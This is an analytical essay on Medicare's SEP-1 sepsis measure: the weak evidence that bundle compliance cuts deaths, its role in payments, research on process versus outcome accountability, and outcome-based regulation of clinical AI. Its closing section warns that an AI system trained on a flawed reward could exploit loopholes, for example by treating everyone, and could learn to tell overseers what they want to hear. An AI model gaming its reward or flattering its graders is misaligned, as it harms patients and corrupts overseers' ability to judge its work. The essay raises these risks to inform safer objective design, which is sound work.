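In 2015, Medicare introduced a more elaborate process measure for sepsis, SEP-1. OR Manager (2025) lists the main requirements: blood cultures, broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of onset, rapid fluids, and drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids fail. Patients with low blood pressure or a very high lactate should receive 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram within three hours, which is 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram person.

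Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) explains that a hospital gets no credit for a patient if staff miss even one step. Suppose staff complete each step 95% of the time, independently of the others. They will pass 77% of cases that need five steps, but only 66% of cases that need eight. Patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, need more steps, so hospitals will fail more often with their sickest patients even if staff are equally careful with everyone. Those patients are also more likely to die, so simply comparing death rates between cases that passed and cases that failed will make compliance look more protective than it is.

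### Does compliance save lives?

*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of the measure. Twelve compared patients who received the full bundle with patients who did not. Five of these found fewer deaths in at least some groups of patients, and seven found no significant difference. None of the 17 studies assigned treatment at random, and the reviewers judged none to have a low risk of bias.

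Four of the studies show how much the answer depends on adjusting for differences between patients.

| Patients | Died, full bundle | Died, incomplete bundle | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients at 3,241 hospitals | 21.7% | 30.3% | Deaths 5.7 percentage points lower with the full bundle |
| Patients at 7 US hospitals | 11.0% | 18.4% | No significant difference |
| Patients at 4 US hospitals | 16.6% | 19.5% | Almost no difference |
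| Patients with low blood pressure at 34 US hospitals | 35.7% | 24.8% | No significant difference |

Townsend and colleagues' study of Medicare patients is the strongest evidence for SEP-1. It matched patients on their other illnesses, source of infection and severity, but those with incomplete care were still much more likely to have septic shock. Among patients with septic shock, 38% died with the full six-hour bundle and 35% died without it. Ford and colleagues conclude that the matching probably left some differences in severity.

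Vague symptoms may explain much of the rest. A patient with a fever and an obvious wound infection is likely to get the full bundle promptly, while one who is confused and weak may not. Patients with vague symptoms also die more often, even after allowing for delays in treatment. The seven-hospital study in the table adjusted for such symptoms, while none of the studies that found a benefit did. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports the same result from a later study of 590 patients at four academic hospitals. The link between compliance and survival disappeared once researchers accounted for age, other illnesses and complex symptoms.

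The other five studies in the review compared death rates before and after Medicare introduced SEP-1. The largest covered 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, where short-term mortality was 20.3% before and 20.4% after. Another, at 11 hospitals, found that mortality afterwards was within 0.1 percentage points of what earlier trends predicted. Only one of the five found a benefit, but it did not account for earlier trends, and the hospital had started its own sepsis improvement programme at the same time. Several of the studies found that staff ordered more lactate tests and gave more broad-spectrum antibiotics, so the measure did change what hospitals did.

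Defenders of sepsis bundles can cite an earlier meta-analysis of 17 observational studies, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch. Patients treated with a bundle that included antibiotics and fluids had higher odds of survival, with pooled odds ratios between 1.2 and 2.0. This supports treating sepsis in an organised way, but it offers less support for SEP-1's particular deadlines and doses because, as Ford and colleagues point out, the benefit appeared regardless of how soon patients received antibiotics or how much fluid they got. In a New York study, mortality rose with each hour's delay in completing a similar bundle, but the researchers excluded patients who never completed it.

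The negative results are uncertain too. In the seven-hospital study, the adjusted odds of death with the full bundle could plausibly have been anywhere from 54% lower to 18% higher, so a large benefit is still possible. Prompt treatment may help patients, but the evidence shows that the all-or-nothing score is a poor guide to whether a hospital saves lives. The rise in bundle compliance after COMPOSER's introduction is therefore weak evidence that COMPOSER helped patients. Gabriel Wardi, who helped develop COMPOSER, also co-wrote the review, which urges Medicare to reconsider paying hospitals for compliance.

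### SEP-1 in Medicare payments

Medicare has kept the measure. It withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their total scores. The total is about $1.9 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) lists SEP-1 among the measures for every year through fiscal 2032.

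For the current year, hospitals begin to earn achievement points at 61.8% compliance and reach the benchmark at 86.1%, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). Safety measures make up a quarter of the total score, so SEP-1 accounts for about 4% of the total if all six count equally. The studies in Ford and colleagues' review used data from before these payments began, when hospitals only had to report their compliance, so they can't show what the payments have changed.

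Medicare is also adding an outcome measure. From fiscal 2030, it will count readmissions within 30 days of a sepsis stay when it decides which hospitals to penalize. In 2026 it asked for comments on a measure of sepsis deaths that would adjust for how ill patients were.

In *SHM Submits Comments on Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment Systems* (2026), the Society of Hospital Medicine supports moving from SEP-1 to the mortality measure, but asks Medicare to check that hospitals cannot improve their results by changing how they code diagnoses. Recording more mild infections as sepsis, for instance, would lower the death rate. Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patient advocacy group, wants to keep SEP-1 alongside the new measures because the first hours of care strongly affect the outcome, and no other national measure checks what hospitals do in those hours. This is a good reason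 to have a process measure for sepsis, though not necessarily SEP-1.

A process measure can also reward paperwork. Medicare proposed to check whether each adult patient's record contains an advance care plan or a note of a discussion about one. The Society of Hospital Medicine objected that this would not assess the quality of the conversation and that staff would probably copy the same text throughout the record. Medicare adopted the measure anyway (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective*, 2026).

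### Holding people accountable for process or results

Results on hospital measures depend both on the effect of rewarding a process and on whether it was the right process. Psychologists have separated the two by telling participants that they will have to justify either how they reached a judgement or how accurate it was. In two such experiments that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported in 1996, accountability for the procedure improved people's probability judgements, while accountability for the outcome mainly made their estimates noisier.

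Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and found that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy and process, and its views should be unknown, because people who know them tend to adopt them instead of thinking harder. Extra effort can also lead to worse judgments. People who expect to justify a prediction sometimes give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because ignoring information is hard to defend.

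The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in 2011 that process accountability improved judgements when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Diagnosis often involves the second kind of judgement. For example, a normal temperature is reassuring in most patients, but much less so in someone whose immune system is too weak to produce a fever.

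In a longer experiment, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing what they knew, which improved the accuracy of others. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

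The forecasters had months of practice and could learn from the results of earlier questions, which may explain why outcome accountability did so much better in the tournament than in the 1996 experiments. A doctor who sees a patient once and never hears what happened cannot learn this way.

### Regulating clinical AI by patient outcomes

John Ayers and colleagues at the University of California San Diego want regulators to judge medical AI by its effect on patients. Digital Health Insights' *What role should patient outcomes play in AI regulation?* (2024) describes their proposal, which would require companies to show a clinically important improvement, ideally in a randomised trial, before selling a tool. They were responding to a US executive order, since revoked, that they thought relied too heavily on technical requirements, such as registering code and running tests chosen by regulators.

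"Process" here means what a company does while developing a system, not how the system decides about a patient. A regulator could drop the technical requirements and still expect a sepsis model to prompt for a missing lactate test.

Ayers and colleagues use the original Epic model as an example. It missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis, and of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 7% whom doctors had not already treated promptly. They ask whether hospitals would have bought it so readily if regulators had required a rigorous assessment. Hospitals probably would not have, but a fair test of the model's predictions would have been enough to reveal these failures, since researchers found them by comparing its alerts with hospital records. A trial is more useful for a model that predicts well, because good predictions may still not help anyone.

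Trials take time, though. Suppose a sepsis model reduced mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, the benefit that Boussina and colleagues estimated for COMPOSER. A trial would need about 4,100 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The two emergency departments in that study, which saw about eight such patients a day, would need almost three years. A larger network could finish much sooner, but a model, unlike a drug, may not stay the same. The company may update it before the trial ends, and hospitals can retrain Epic's revised model on their own data.

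Ayers and colleagues concede that their proposal would be demanding and may not suit every use of AI, according to UC San Diego's *Paper Calls for Patient-First Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) describes a later report in the same journal that recommends broader oversight by the Food and Drug Administration and better tools for measuring how well AI works in clinical settings. Such tools could check a model after each update, which a single trial before sale cannot do.

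Even a good trial may leave a hospital unsure what to fix. If mortality did not fall, the hospital would have to look at the process to find out whether the model missed patients, nurses ignored its alerts, or the treatment came too late to matter.

### From hospitals to trained systems

The four-hour measure is the clearest warning for developers. A developer who rewarded fast treatment only in patients with a final diagnosis of sepsis would recreate its loophole, because the system could treat everyone else without penalty. Doctors had other reasons to avoid unnecessary treatment, including professional standards and concern for their patients. An AI system would probably exploit the loophole more thoroughly than doctors did, because training adjusts it to whatever raises the reward. Developers can close the loophole by scoring decisions about every patient who might have had sepsis, using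 only what was known when the system decided.

SEP-1 scores compliance with a fixed list of treatments, so the disappointing evidence on it is a stronger argument against training a system to follow a checklist than against scoring its judgement. A system rewarded for ordering tests according to their value of information could treat an obvious infection and a vague case differently without losing points.

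Developers also have some advantages over Medicare. SEP-1's deadlines run from "time zero", the moment when a patient first met the criteria, and reviewers disagree about that moment in almost two-thirds of cases. Software can apply one definition consistently, although that definition may be wrong. Developers can also test an objective in simulation and change it before it affects any patient, whereas Medicare introduced the four-hour rule without a field test and needed years to correct it.

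The psychology experiments are harder to apply to AI, because they rely on people wanting to look competent in front of others. But Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability worked best when people did not know what their audience wanted to hear. This has a close counterpart in training, where a system that receives thousands of grades from the same overseer has many chances to learn what that overseer wants to hear.
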